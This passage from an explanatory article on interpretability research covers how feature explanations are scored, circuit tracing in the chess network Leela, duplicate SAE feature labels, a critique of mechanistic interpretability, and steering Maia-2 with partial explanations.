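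To find out why a feature scores badly, we can change one part of the procedure at a time. If a person writes a new description and the score rises, the old description was at fault. If another model gets a higher score with the same description, the first scorer was too weak. We can also test the scorer on artificial features with known descriptions, such as "the word ends in -ing". If it does badly on these, its low scores for real features are weak evidence. When several good explainers and scorers all fail, the feature itself is more likely to be the cause, but the models may all miss the same kinds of pattern. Feldhus and Kopf raise the possibility that language models favour simple descriptions, such as the names of cities, and miss grammatical relations between words.

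### Unexplained links in a circuit

Researchers often explain features to trace a circuit, the chain of features leading from an input to an output. Every feature in the chain needs an explanation. If 80% of features had explanations, and the explained features were spread at random, a chain of six would be fully explained only 26% of the time. The figure falls to about 9% using the share of transcoder features in each layer of Zhang's network that passed an F1 score of 0.9.

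Lin and colleagues traced such a chain in a position where White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers switched off the "own pawn" feature on the square g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. The checkmate's low probability therefore depends on this pawn, even though the pawn plays no part in the checkmate.

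They explain the connection through two later features, one that responds to queen exchanges and one that responds to threats from the opponent's rook or queen. But directly changing the first raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, and copying the second to another square lowered the probability of the pawn capture by only 3.2. Both effects are tiny compared with the 62-point jump from switching off the pawn feature. The two features may matter more in combination, since effects in a network don't simply add up. But more likely, most of the influence passes through features that the explanation leaves out.

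We can measure cause and effect even when we can't explain the link. We know that the g2 pawn makes the network hesitate, and could use this to look for other positions where it misses a checkmate. But we don't know why the pawn has this effect, so we can't predict in which positions a pawn will have it. Such links are also easy to overlook. Lin and colleagues found several features in different layers that all carry information about a bishop's control of h7, and switching off any one of them had little effect. An unexplained feature could also seem unimportant if other features carry the same information.

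Even a correct label may not identify a single feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features from two language models that researchers had labelled by hand. About 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". A claim that a model uses its "plural nouns" feature could refer to any of these 101. Naming the layer and the part of the network narrows this down, but the 101 features are in only 18 such places, so an average of between five and six features in each place still share the label. The researchers' notes show that some of these features respond to plural nouns mainly in scientific texts, and others in several languages, differences that could matter in a circuit.

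McCann proposes testing whether a description can distinguish a feature from its closest neighbours, using texts that activate one but not the other. A description such as "plural nouns" that fits both equally well will do no better than chance. The test would therefore identify labels that are accurate but too general. Studying circuits can also help, since Lin and colleagues found many features easier to interpret as part of a chain than on their own.

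### Can complex networks have short explanations?

Some critics think the search for such explanations is a mistake. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that large neural networks resemble the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce the overall behaviour. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. The commentary argues that if a paragraph could describe everything the model does, we could probably replace the model with something far smaller.

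This is a good argument against explaining a whole network in a paragraph, but it doesn't show that individual features or procedures are beyond explanation. A telephone directory holds millions of facts, and we can still explain in one sentence how to look up a number. A network might similarly apply fairly simple procedures to a vast store of facts. We have to find out case by case whether it does.

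The commentary's point about exceptions is harder to answer. Short explanations describe typical cases, but much of a network's complexity may be there to handle unusual ones, where the risks often lie. A rule with an F1 of 0.9 can still be wrong on the inputs that matter most. The commentary also cites the field's record, including Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to give SAEs a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

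It recommends working from the top down instead, by looking for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty and then strengthening or weakening those patterns. Researchers then don't need to explain every feature. But if they start from a property they can name, they will only find what they look for, so this approach doesn't overcome the limits of human vocabulary.

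Partial explanations can still be useful, as Jiao and colleagues showed with Maia-2. They took positions in which the network blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones, and amplified the SAE entries most closely associated with a relevant concept, such as a threat to a particular piece. At the lowest skill level, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random entries raised it only to 16.3%. The researchers did not need to know what most of the dictionary's 16,384 entries do. However, retraining the network's output layer for each concept raised the share to 82.8%, so amplifying the entries achieved only about 40% of the improvement that retraining did.

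The value of a partial explanation depends on the question. A single well-tested feature can show that a network uses a concept, but it is much harder to show that a network does not use one, because the concept may still influence the network through unexplained features. The skin-lesion classifier described earlier had learned to stop treating a coloured patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. Anyone who checked only for this change would have approved the classifier, although it still misclassified most malignant lesions with a patch.
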